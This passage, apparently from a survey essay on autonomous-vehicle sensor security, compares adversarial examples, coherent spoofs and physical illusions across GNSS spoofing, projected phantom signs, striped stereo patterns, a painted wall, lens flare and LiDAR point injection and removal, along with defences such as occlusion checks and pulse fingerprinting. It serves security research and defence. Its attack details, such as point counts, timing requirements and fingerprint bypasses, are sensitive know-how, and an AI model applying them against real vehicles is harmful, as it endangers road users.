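Jamming can also make a false scene easier to keep coherent. In another attack, Liu and Papadimitratos jammed GNSS and falsified only the Wi-Fi position, which left no other source to conflict with it. The loss of GNSS was itself a warning sign, but they report that applications often don't tell the user about it.

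An attacker doesn't always need the sources to agree. When Liu and Papadimitratos falsified only GNSS, the phone's combined position still ended up near the false one because the software gave GNSS more weight than the conflicting network position. A disagreement protects a vehicle only if the software checks for it and responds, so a spoof needs to be consistent only across the readings that the software compares.

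Extra receivers of the same kind can help too. Tippenhauer and colleagues proved that a single transmitting antenna makes every GNSS receiver in range compute the same false location, though with different clock errors. Two receivers mounted 4 m apart on a truck would therefore report the same position, even though they cannot be in the same place. To keep the reported positions 4 m apart, an attacker must transmit from particular places. For a given satellite position, two receivers restrict the transmitter to a curved surface, three to a line on that surface, four to at most two points, and five or more to at most one.

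Transmitter positions that produce the false scene always exist if the false positions keep the receivers' formation and relative clock errors. Shifting and rotating the false formation back onto the real one moves each claimed satellite position to where its transmitter would have to be. This preserves all distances, so if a satellite is claimed to be at its true position, the only exact transmitter position for five receivers may be about 20,000 km away. Measurement noise allows the attacker some error in placing the transmitters, but an attack that is possible in theory can still be extremely awkward to carry out.

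The false scene also has to match the directions the signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer transmits everything from one place. Psiaki and Humphreys estimate that a receiver can measure the phase of the radio wave to about a fortieth of a cycle, enough to determine direction to about 3° with antennas only 10 cm apart. The three false ranges in the car example would pass the residual test because they are consistent with each other, but they would fail a direction test.

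Evidence on attacks against combined sensors is still limited. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of the 59 attacks they classified under object detection or localization had been tested with sensor fusion.

### When the vehicle moves

A false scene can develop plausibly over time and still fail to respond to the vehicle's actions. Suppose a spoofer makes a stationary car appear 20 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. If the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², it covers 10.4 m in the first second, so a real stationary car would then be 9.6 m away. A spoof prepared in advance for a constant speed would show the car 6.1 m away, which is 3.5 m too close.

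The false car would now seem to be reversing towards the vehicle at 25 km/h, having accelerated backwards exactly as hard as the vehicle braked. This is barely possible for a single moment, and the definition is broad enough that readings that don't fit the scene the attacker intended may still fit another one. But the scene needed to explain the readings gets stranger with every further movement. If the vehicle steers left, a false car that stays straight ahead must have slid left too.

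To keep the scene coherent, the attacker must calculate what the sensors would report after each actual movement and change the signals accordingly. Psiaki and Humphreys conclude that for some stealthy GNSS attacks, the attacker would need a fast sensor to track the movement between the transmitter and the victim's antenna. They describe a defence for aircraft that exploits this requirement. Wind and steering shake the aircraft in ways that its IMU measures but an attacker on the ground can hardly predict. If the same small movements don't appear in the satellite signals, the signals are probably false.

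The vehicle's response can also help the attacker. Xu and colleagues describe "multi-round" attacks, in which one false reading changes what the vehicle perceives next. For example, a false GNSS position can make the software look for a traffic light in the wrong part of a genuine camera image, so the vehicle runs a red light. This attack works even though the camera image and the GNSS position don't fit the same scene. Only 3 of the 42 works they considered on this point explored multi-round attacks.

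### What the attacker has to know

An adversarial object produces largely consistent sensor readings because it is physically present. A patterned sign beside the road appears larger as the car approaches, shifts in view when the car turns, and looks right from every camera. The attacker has to find a pattern that the learned function, *f*, gets wrong. Spoofing can work even if the network handles ordinary scenes perfectly well, but the attacker has to calculate *h*(*w*′), the readings that the false scene would produce, for every sensor that matters.

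The two attacks therefore require different knowledge:

| | Adversarial object | Coherent spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Its weights, repeated access to its outputs, or a similar network | Little or nothing, if it handles the imitated scene normally |
| Sensor | Roughly how it records the object | Its signals and timing |
| Victim's position and movement | The range of likely views | The actual position, updated as the vehicle moves |
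| True scene | Mainly the surroundings of the object | Any real signal or object that could contradict the false scene |
| Control over time | Often ends once the object is in place | Continues throughout the deception |

An attack can be called "white-box" even if the attacker knows nothing about the vehicle's neural networks. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes GPS spoofing as "usually" white-box because the attacker must know how the satellites and receivers work.

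Modas and colleagues also treat both attacks as adversarial perturbations. Their formal definition requires the altered signal to stay close enough to the original that the attack doesn't considerably change or destroy the information in it. This fits an altered image reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the replayed GPS signals in their survey, because those signals contained information about a different place and shifted positions by hundreds of kilometres in simulation.

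Much of the theory on spoofing assumes a very capable attacker. Tippenhauer and colleagues suppose that the attacker knows where the victims are, and acknowledge that their attacker models are very strong. Such models are useful for working out which attacks are possible, but they are little help in estimating how often those attacks will succeed on a road. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors, software or current state. For instance, they doubt the practicality of an attack that calculates false GPS signals from the victim's own LiDAR data, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

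An insider can remove some of these obstacles. Psiaki and Humphreys give the example of a fishing captain who wants to hide a trip into protected waters from the boat's tracker. The captain can measure the distance to the antenna directly and block the real signals with a metal can. A truck driver who wants to mislead a fleet operator would have similar advantages, whereas someone attacking a passing car has to estimate its position and movement from outside.

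Some attacks require knowledge of both the sensor and the network. A spoofer who can inject only a few LiDAR points may not be able to reproduce a whole car, but can place the points where a particular network will mistake them for one. Such an attack depends on the sensor's timing and on an error in *f*.

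## Three questions that separate the two attacks, tested on camera cases

A LiDAR attack that relies on both the sensor's timing and an error in *f* is hard to classify, and so are several camera attacks. Three questions help to sort them. These questions follow from the definitions of adversarial examples and coherent spoofs, not from a published classification.

- Are the readings an honest report of the scene? They are if *y* = *h*(*w*), apart from ordinary noise.
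- Could some plausible scene have produced the readings? If the readings are accurate, the true scene obviously could, so the question only helps when it is about scenes in which the vehicle's reaction would be right.
- Would another competent model, or a person given the same readings, also err? The person has to look at the camera's images, not through the windscreen, because eyes may pick up details that the camera missed.

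Nobody can check every plausible scene, so testing other models and people is partly a way to find out whether a matching scene exists. Success is stronger evidence than failure. A model can reliably get the right answer only if the readings contain enough information, but ten models may all fail either because the information is missing or because they share a weakness.

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign causes a car to drive past it. The camera records the sign and the sticker accurately. A junction with no stop sign, where the car would be right to drive on, wouldn't produce the same image. People can still read the sign, and most other networks probably can too, since published sticker attacks rarely worked on commercial cars.

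A car's GNSS receiver can pick up a full set of matching false signals and report a position one street away. The measured ranges are false, but a car that really was one street away would measure the same ones. Any working receiver would calculate the same wrong position from them, and so would a person doing the calculation by hand.

### Projected pedestrians and half-second stop signs

A projected image of a pedestrian is harder to classify as sensor spoofing or an adversarial example. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested how driver-assistance systems react to "phantoms", which are images without depth that appear on a road or a screen. They used a Tesla Model X, with two successive versions of Tesla's driving computer, and the Mobileye 630, a camera device that alerts the driver.

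A projected image of a pedestrian on the road made the Tesla slow from 18 to 14 mph. Projected lane markings led it across the yellow line into the oncoming lane, according to Paganini (2020), whose article reproduces the research team's own summary. For the billboard version, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch screen. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

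*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a 2020 magazine report copied by Ben-Gurion University, says that images shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and that an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye. These systems are old, so the exposure times are out of date, but it is still worth asking what kind of error the systems made.

The camera readings were accurate in all these tests. Light did fall on the road in the shape of a person. Mobileye made much the same point when the team reported its findings. According to the team's account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, the company saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" because the device had seen an image of a street sign. Tesla declined to comment because the team had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. The team replied that this feature had nothing to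 do with the sudden braking for a phantom or the lane change.

Nassi and colleagues agreed that phantoms are "definitely not bugs", at least in the sense of coding mistakes that a programmer could patch. They blamed the training, since nobody had taught the models to distinguish real objects from fake ones. That is a better diagnosis than Mobileye's, because the purpose of recognising signs is to obey the ones that apply to the road, and a sign in a burger advertisement isn't one of them.

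Could a real pedestrian or a real sign have produced the same images? The team's countermeasure, GhostBusters, provides the best evidence. It combines four small networks, each of which examines a different property of a detected sign:

- Context: the network sees only the surroundings, with the sign masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- Surface: it looks for texture that a real sign wouldn't have, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
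- Light: it checks whether the brightness is unusual, as it often is in a projection.
- Depth: it uses the movement between frames to check whether the sign stands out from its background.

A final model combines the four results. In tests by Nassi and colleagues, it detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs, while a single network they trained for the same job detected 97.6%. The camera images therefore nearly always contained enough information to identify a phantom.

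These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. The test set had 5,108 images, and even if all of them had shown real signs, zero mistakes would still be compatible with rejecting one real sign in 1,700. The phantoms were also projected onto nine surfaces, some of them uneven, and a bright modern screen can show a much cleaner stop sign. The sign's brief appearance wouldn't necessarily reveal that it is fake either, because a driver may see a real sign for only half a second through a gap between two lorries.

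Still, the mistakes that projected phantoms cause look like errors of the learned function. The phantoms meet the definition of an adversarial example, since somebody chose the input to cause an error and the right answer was available. Unlike stickers, they don't have to be tuned to a particular network. Without GhostBusters, seven road-sign detectors classified between 81% and nearly 100% of the phantoms as real.

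Researchers use both terms for phantom attacks, so their terminology doesn't settle which kind of attack these are. *Phantom of the ADAS* calls its work a new class of adversarial attack, whereas PhaDe, one of two phantom detectors from 2024 that cite it, has "spoofing attack" in its title.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a projection has no depth for them to measure. Nassi and colleagues found that the car still acted on what the camera detected. They suspected a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which one sensor is enough to justify braking. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, told the magazine that LiDAR would have defeated the attack. His argument is more convincing for the pedestrian than for the stop sign, because a real stop sign is also flat. Ben Nassi replied that a car that ignores anything only one sensor detects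 will probably have some accidents.

### Stripes that change an object's distance

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the images from two cameras mounted side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones. If the cameras are *b* metres apart and the lens has a focal length of *F* pixels, an object that shifts by *d* pixels is at a distance of

*z* = *Fb*/*d*.

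If *b* is 0.3 m and *F* is 1,000 pixels, an object 10 m away shifts by 30 pixels. The software finds this shift by searching the right-hand image for the best match to each part of the left-hand one.

Repeating patterns interfere with the search. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 40 pixels matches almost as well as the correct 30. These shifts correspond to distances of 15 m and 7.5 m. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem as

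*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*),

where *C* measures how badly pixel *x* matches at shift *d*, *s* is the width of one repeat and *n* is any whole number.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can use this ambiguity to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. They tested two classical matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. A car braking hard from 40 km/h needs about 9 m to stop, so an error of that size could easily cause a collision.

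Their driving test used the opposite error, in which something seems too close. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, and simulations reproduced the attack at up to 40 km/h. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car seem closer than it was (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots*, 2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

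Not every repeating pattern works. In *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch 7 m away produced an estimate of 7.1 m, and the attack worked only with a more elaborate arrangement of gaps. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) falls somewhere in between, identifying block repetition as one of the three properties that matter most. It reports physical tests on a ground vehicle, though without a LiDAR to measure the true distances. The results may disagree because the correct match and the wrong ones score almost equally, so small details determine which one is chosen. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the vulnerability to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct their alignment, which fits this explanation.

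The stripes are hard to classify with the three questions. Both cameras record the pattern accurately, so this isn't spoofing in the sense used here. But the same stripes at a different distance would produce almost the same pixels inside the pattern. Both neural networks and classical algorithms, which are not trained, make the error, so it can't be a quirk of one set of weights.

A person shown the same two images would probably get the distance roughly right, because the edges of the pattern and the rest of the car are still visible. The images therefore contain enough information, even though the striped part alone does not. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences failed. Their own defence uses the similarity scores of possible matches to detect and suppress wrong distances, so it addresses the ambiguity directly instead of adding training examples.

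### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober published a video of a test in which a polystyrene wall, painted to look like the road ahead, blocked a road. ZME Science reported that a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, drove through the wall at 40 mph, while a car with LiDAR stopped. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody was hurt but a similar failure could plausibly cause harm.

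Tesla's supporters had many objections to the test. Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's basic system, instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving. The LiDAR came from Luminar, which sells such sensors, and one critic alleged that the company had paid Rober. He had also filmed several takes.

Critics also claimed that Rober had switched Autopilot off before the impact. Tangermann, in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, quotes Rober's answer that it disengaged 17 frames before the wall without his touching the pedals. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, the car was then about 10 m from the wall and needed about 23 m to stop, so Autopilot had already failed to brake in time when it disengaged.

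Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on, as Dnistran (2025) describes in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*. An older Model Y failed to detect the wall on several attempts, and the driver had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, computer and software stopped by itself every time. Neither vehicle used LiDAR.

This suggests that a camera can be enough, but the test changed too many things at once to show why. The newer cameras record more detail, so the two vehicles didn't have the same readings. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions another complaint, that the light was different for the Cybertruck.

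The wall is real, and the cameras photograph it accurately. From one carefully chosen viewpoint, an open road could produce nearly the same image, but the two images diverge as the car moves. Suppose the wall is 60 m ahead and the painting includes a tree that appears to be 120 m away and is 60 pixels tall in the image. After the car has driven 20 m, a real tree would be 100 m away and 72 pixels tall. The painted tree, on a wall now 40 m away, is 90 pixels tall. At 40 mph, the car covers those 20 m in just over a second and still has room to stop.

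A driving model that uses several frames therefore has, in principle, the information it needs. With a single frame, the decision depends on smaller clues such as the wall's edge, its shadow or mismatched lighting.

Models differ in how well they use such clues. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested depth models on 404 images of flat illusions, and larger models weren't reliably better:

| Model | Parameters | Illusions that fooled it |
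|---|---:|---:|
| Depth-Anything-V2, small | 24.8 million | 28.2% |
| Depth-Anything-V2, large | 335.3 million | 35.9% |
| Depth-Anything-3, small | 24.8 million | 68.3% |
| Depth-Anything-3, large | 410.9 million | 34.9% |
| DepthPro | 952.0 million | 27.5% |

Even the best model in this table failed on more than a quarter of the images. But most illusions didn't fool most of these models, so many of the images must contain usable evidence of flatness.

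### Light and scratches that exploit a model

Strong light can interfere with a camera without exploiting a model. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) describes research on cameras that merge several exposures into one image. Pulsed light made these cameras produce images that were too dark, too bright or distorted, which is mostly jamming.

*DoubleStar* (2021) uses light to attack the stereo cameras that drones and vehicles use to avoid obstacles. It combines a weakness in stereo matching with lens flare, the bright spots that appear in a photograph when strong light reflects and scatters inside the lens. If these spots appear in both images, the software may match them and calculate a distance, as it would for a solid object. *DoubleStar* calls the result fake obstacle depth, and a drone or car may respond to it by stopping or moving away.

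Are those readings accurate? Each pixel is supposed to record the light arriving from one direction. A flare spot is a false reading because its light entered the lens from a different direction than the image shows. This is true even though the light is real and low sun causes lens flare without any attacker. The light from a projected pedestrian is also real, but the camera records it accurately because it comes from the part of the road where the image shows it.

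The lens flare is also a poor imitation of an obstacle. A person looking at the two images would usually recognise it, so the attack needs matching software that treats the spots as part of the scene. The sensor and the model both contribute to the failure, because there would be no fake obstacle if the lens produced no flare or the software ignored it.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a similar combination without a lamp. A scratched glass cover over the camera sends some of the incoming light to the wrong pixels, which makes the reading false, and the attacker adapts the attack to the model that estimates depth. The attack also shifted the distances from a commercial stereo camera when only one of its two lenses had a scratched cover, even though the other image was clean.

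The experiments on defences show how much this attack depends on the model. Training on scratched images didn't stop the attack once the attacker had adapted it to the retrained model. Cleaning up the images with software only partly worked, and two such methods left roughly 30% to 45% of the depth error in daylight. But the attacker needs access to the camera, and wiping or replacing the cover would remove the cause. The same is true of the attack in Laskov (2026), *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, which uses tape over a LiDAR or a camera.

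### Where the cases belong

The striped car and the painted wall could reasonably be called physical illusions. A physical illusion is a real object whose accurate readings nearly match those of a different plausible scene, for particular sensors and a particular period. In symbols, *y* = *h*(*w*) ≈ *h*(*w*′), where *w* is the actual scene and *w*′ is the other one. The readings in a coherent spoof also fit *w*′, but they differ from *h*(*w*).

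The mixed attacks with flare and scratches belong in both existing categories, because the reading is false and the model also makes an avoidable error on it.

| Case | Are the readings accurate? | Do they fit a plausible false scene? | Do others err? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | Yes | No | Rarely | Adversarial example |
| Matching false GNSS signals | No | Yes | Yes | Coherent spoof |
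| Projected pedestrian or sign | Yes | Only roughly | Many detectors, but usually not people | Adversarial example |
| Stripes on a car | Yes | Yes, within the pattern | Many stereo methods, but probably not people | Physical illusion |
| Wall painted as a road | Yes | Yes, from one viewpoint | Some models, fewer as the car approaches | Physical illusion at first, then an error of *f* |
| Lens flare or a scratched cover | No | Poorly | Depends on the model | False reading plus an error of *f* |

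The answers for people are judgements, since none of these experiments gave people exactly the vehicle's readings. The row for projections could also change, because a screen showing a convincing stop sign of the right size in the right place would be closer to an illusion, at least for a camera.

An illusion has practical features of both attacks. Like a coherent spoof, it can leave a model with too little information to find the right answer. But the sensor receives no counterfeit signal, so even a camera that perfectly authenticated its input would photograph the painted wall. Another measurement, such as a LiDAR range or a second viewpoint, helps.

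### Whether the distinction is only one of degree

A sceptic could reply that these categories just divide a continuous range. Every attack eventually changes the software's input, and real readings contain noise, so the readings from two scenes can overlap a little or a lot.

How well a reading fits a false scene is a matter of degree. A tenth of a second into the approach to the painted wall, the painted tree and a real one would differ in height by about one pixel, which noise could easily hide. After just over a second, they would differ by 18 pixels. There is no precise moment when the illusion ends and the model's error begins, and better cameras would end the illusion sooner.

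Accuracy is less a matter of degree, because a GNSS range either matches the distance to the satellite, within normal error, or doesn't. A very slow spoof can stay within that error for a while, but to put a car on the wrong street it eventually has to produce ranges that are plainly wrong. A sticker never has to make the camera record anything false, however large or effective it is.

As long as two scenes produce readings that differ by more than noise, a better model can make fewer mistakes. At the end of the range, the readings are the same, and the model can only go by how common each scene is. If open roads are 999 times as common as walls that look exactly like them, the most accurate possible model will classify every such reading as open road. It will be right in 99.9% of these cases, but a car that relies on it will hit every one of those walls.

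## LiDAR spoofing, from exploiting the network to imitating an object

Research on LiDAR spoofing comes close to a controlled experiment on the two kinds of attack. From 2019 onwards, researchers repeatedly attacked the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, in the same way, by sending counterfeit laser pulses into its receiver. The number of points they could control grew from about 60 to more than 6,000. With 60 points, a false car appeared only because a network made a mistake, but with 6,000 an attacker could imitate a real car's LiDAR returns.

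A counterfeit pulse makes the LiDAR measure the wrong distance in the direction it is scanning at that moment. The point for that direction moves closer or farther away but can't move sideways. To make a car appear on an empty road, an attacker therefore has to move many points from whatever lies behind the fake car to where its surface would be.

### Sixty points aimed at one network

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, could reliably inject about 60 points across 8° of the sensor's horizontal view. They recorded these points from a real LiDAR indoors and added them to point clouds that Baidu had collected on California roads. They ran the combined data through Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

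Injecting points without regard to the network didn't make Apollo report an obstacle in any of the team's tests. They tried the recorded patterns as they were, then at 100 different angles, and finally tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each, placed 4 to 6 m away.

The team then optimised the points against Apollo's network, whose internal workings they knew. In the usual definition of an adversarial example, a limit ε keeps the change small. Here, the limit was the set *A* of patterns that the equipment could produce. The attack searched *A* for the pattern *p* that minimised

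*L*(*y* ⊕ *p*),

where ⊕ means merging the points into the real point cloud, and *L* is low when the network reports an obstacle at the chosen place. With 60 points, this succeeded about 75% of the time. The random shapes had failed with more than twice as many points, so what mattered was how well the pattern fitted the network's weaknesses.

This is an adversarial example delivered by spoofing. The reading is false, which makes it spoofing, but it isn't coherent, because a real car a few metres away would return far more than 60 points. The attack works only if the network makes an error that a better one could avoid. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) later supported this with 20 patterns, built by the same method, that fooled a newer version of Apollo but neither of two other detectors.

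Part of the error came from the processing steps before and after the network. Apollo flattened the point cloud into a grid seen from above, which lost much of the height information. One false obstacle built from 20 injected points ended up with 283 points because the software had added reflections from the road surface.

The effects on driving were simulated. In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle brought the vehicle from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. That would take about 12 m/s² of braking, more than most cars can manage. The simulator allowed it because it had no physics engine and moved the vehicle exactly as the software planned. The test is therefore evidence that the software planned a stop, but not of how a real vehicle would have moved.

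### An error that three networks shared

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 LiDAR points and spans about 15°. Sun and colleagues asked why 60 spoofed points spanning 8° could be detected as a car.

Real cars return that few points when another object hides most of the car or when the car is far away. The team took 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and moved their points to just in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. Apollo 5.0 and two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, all still reported every car, with almost the same confidence as before.

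No real car could produce such readings. An unobstructed car 6 m ahead blocks the laser across its whole width, so the LiDAR can't measure the road behind it. This blocking, called occlusion, is a physical invariant, and the three detectors did not account for it. Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons. Networks of this kind mostly combine neighbouring points, but a partly hidden car and the object in front of it can be metres apart, so the network learns to recognise the visible part of the car without using the object that hides the rest. Engineers also want a detector to recognise a car wherever it is, which makes the detector less sensitive to how many points a car should have at a given distance.

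An attacker can fool a LiDAR detector without access to its network by imitating a partly hidden car. Patterns of about 60 points that resembled such a car fooled all three detectors around 80% of the time. PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool in this way as training made them more accurate on ordinary data.

These patterns are still adversarial examples, even though they weren't optimised against any particular network. The point cloud shows the road where a real car would block it, which is evidence that no car is there. All three detectors failed to use this evidence, so they share a weakness.

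Nearly all of these tests were digital. The team recorded only two controlled patterns from a real LiDAR, one with 140 points and one with 47, and added them to the KITTI data. Success rates ranged from 75% to 98%, depending on the detector. The detectors are old, so the percentages are out of date, but the underlying mistake is still useful to test for.

### Putting occlusion back

Adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data, helped only a little. When Sun and colleagues retrained the detectors this way, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 70% on PointPillars and from 88% to 80% on PointRCNN. Accuracy on the real cars that were hardest to detect dropped by more than 10%. The detectors seem to have become less likely to report partly hidden cars instead of learning when a car should be partly hidden.

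A more direct solution is to check for the missing invariant. CARLO, the team's first defence, takes each reported car and examines all the laser directions that pass through the box around it. It calculates

*g* = (points behind the box) / (all points in those directions).

Suppose there are 2,000 such points, and an attacker has moved only 60 of them into the box while the rest lie behind it. Then *g* is 1,940/2,000, or 0.97. A real car blocks most of the directions, so its *g* is much lower. When *g* is inconclusive, a slower test divides the box into small cells and measures how much of it is empty space that the laser crossed. Together, the two tests took about 8.5 milliseconds per car on average.

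CARLO reduced the attacks' average success rate to 5.5%. At most 0.5% of the cars it rejected were real, and all of these were at least 40 m away. The team concluded that such mistakes wouldn't affect immediate driving decisions. That is reasonable in a city, but a car at 100 km/h needs about 55 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s².

Their second defence, SVF, builds occlusion into the learned function. It first arranges the points as they appear from the sensor, where a hidden car and the object hiding it are next to each other. A network then estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector receives these estimates along with the points. SVF reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% and slightly reduced the detector's accuracy. Giving a detector the sensor's view without these estimates didn't help, because the network relied on the other views instead.

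Sun and colleagues also designed attacks to defeat both defences, but these failed. However, they assumed an attacker could inject at most 200 points. They conceded that with about 1,500 points there is "arguably no way" for a model to tell a false car from a real one, and suggested that the vehicle should then brake hard. Braking is the safer mistake if the car might be real, but it is also what an attacker who creates false cars wants.

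### Drawing a whole car

With improved equipment, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) exceeded the earlier limit of 200 points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, they injected more than 6,000 points into a real VLP-16, across more than 80°. They got the same result at every distance they tried, from 2 to 10 m. They could also choose the pattern, and drew recognisable shapes of a car and a person, as well as text.

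A false car no longer had to exploit a weakness in the network. It could have as many points as a real car, in the right places, so the network would be correct to report a car from those readings. For a single VLP-16 over a short period, this meets the definition of a coherent spoof. A camera would still show an empty road, and attacks that try to fool both sensors are a separate problem.

Individual points in the spoofed pattern were off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between frames. Sato and colleagues measured these errors on the sensor but tested their effect on detectors with a mathematical model of the attack. With the VLP-16 version of this model, five types of detector trained on KITTI reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases.

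### What an occlusion check can still do

CARLO can detect little wrong with such a drawing. Each injected point replaces the real point in the same direction, so an attacker who fills the whole outline of a car also creates the gap in the background that a real car would leave. Sato and colleagues conclude that CARLO and SVF can fail here because both rely on the attacker being unable to produce enough precise points.

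Some gaps remain, since only 93% to 99% of the attempted points appeared in the indoor tests. If 95% of 2,000 points move into the box and the other 100 stay behind it, *g* is 0.05. Some laser light also passes through a real car's windows and around its edges, so a threshold low enough to catch the spoofed object could also reject real cars.

The movement between frames is a better clue. If the LiDAR produces ten frames a second, a shift of 35 cm from one frame to the next looks like a sudden movement at about 13 km/h, which a parked car wouldn't make. But this tests motion rather than occlusion, and more precise equipment could reduce the shift.

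An occlusion check still makes the attack harder. About 60 points are enough to fool a vulnerable detector without the check, but an attacker facing it needs well over a thousand, accurately placed across the full width of a car. This works only if the sensor's next pulse is predictable, which is a severe restriction.

### Sensors with unpredictable pulses

Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDAR models and reported detailed injection measurements for seven. They could precisely inject a chosen shape into the point cloud of only one, the VLP-16 from 2016.

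| LiDAR | Feature that interferes with drawing | Points injected | Could the attacker draw a chosen shape? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No, points came in pairs at the same distance |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
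| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No, only scattered parts of it |

The number of false points a LiDAR accepted is a poor guide to its security. The Horizon accepted the most but scattered them at random distances. The OS1-32 accepted very few, mainly because the team's laser didn't match its unusual wavelength.

Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires. An attacker who can't predict the firing time can't choose the distance of the false point. The typical error ranged from about 1.5 m on the Helios to 110 m on the Leddar Pixell.

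In the mathematical model, this reduced the average success rate of false cars to between 16% and 34% for the five detectors trained on KITTI. The training data also made a large difference. When Sato and colleagues trained one detector design on different datasets, the average success rate was 10% for the version in Apollo, 16% with data from Waymo and 100% with nuScenes, another public dataset. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten of the car's points.

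Random timing therefore prevents the coherent spoof, but a detector can still make the older error of reporting a nearby car from a loose scatter of points that doesn't look like one. An occlusion check should be useful again, because the scattered points leave most of the background visible. Sato and colleagues didn't test this check with random timing, but they recommend that work on software defences focus on the newer sensors. The attack on LiDAR positioning in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) also assumes a known scan pattern, so it may work less well on those sensors.

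With pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR sends a pair of pulses for each measurement, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. False pulses sometimes match by chance, which explains the 113 points on the XT32. In the model, about 100 scattered points from the shape of a car were still enough for most detectors to detect a car, so a fingerprint of this strength reduced the success of false cars by only 3% on average.

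A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting the same power among *N* pulses reduces the range by roughly a factor of √*N*, so a sensor with four pulses instead of one can measure only about half as far. Random timing does not reduce range or increase the risk to eyes. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other rather than to block attacks.

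### Making real objects disappear

Hiding an object requires much less control than faking one. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, and the points on a pedestrian or car jump to random distances. The papers mostly call this spoofing or a removal attack, but it is closer to jamming, because the attacker doesn't choose where the points end up. Since the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR will fire, randomizing its pulse timing doesn't prevent the attack.

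In an outdoor test by Sato and colleagues, flooding a real LiDAR hid five cars from one of Apollo's detectors for more than ten seconds. The study tested crashes only in simulation, where vehicles travelling at 40 km/h with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c or the Helios hit the car ahead in all ten runs if the attack began at least 18 m away. If it began at 10 m, they almost always stopped in time because the software had already detected the car. The vehicle with the fingerprinted XT32 never crashed.

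That last result, which seemed to strongly support fingerprinting, held for only about two years. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that a more concentrated flood matched the fingerprint often enough to get through. The attacker needs to know roughly when the sensor scans the target, but not when it fires each pulse. In stationary tests, the attack removed 96% of the points in the attacked part of the XT32's view and hid a real car 12 m away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

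The same study moved the attack from the laboratory to a private test road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h while roadside equipment tracked the sensor from as far as 110 m away. The aim was to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. With the Livox Horizon, the attack succeeded in at least 96% of frames at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian. Even hard braking from that speed takes about 20 m, so a car that detected the pedestrian any later would not have room to stop.

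Results for the Hesai AT128, a fingerprinted sensor, were less clear. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 m but in only half of those between 20 and 30 m. Even without an attack, however, the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at 20 to 30 m, so the test provides very little evidence about whether the fingerprint gave any protection at that range.

Sato and colleagues could still create false objects only on an older sensor, the VLP-32c. They injected about 1,000 points of a false wall into one mounted on a car moving at 60 km/h. A wall is easier to fake than a car on this sensor because it matters less that the points come in pairs.

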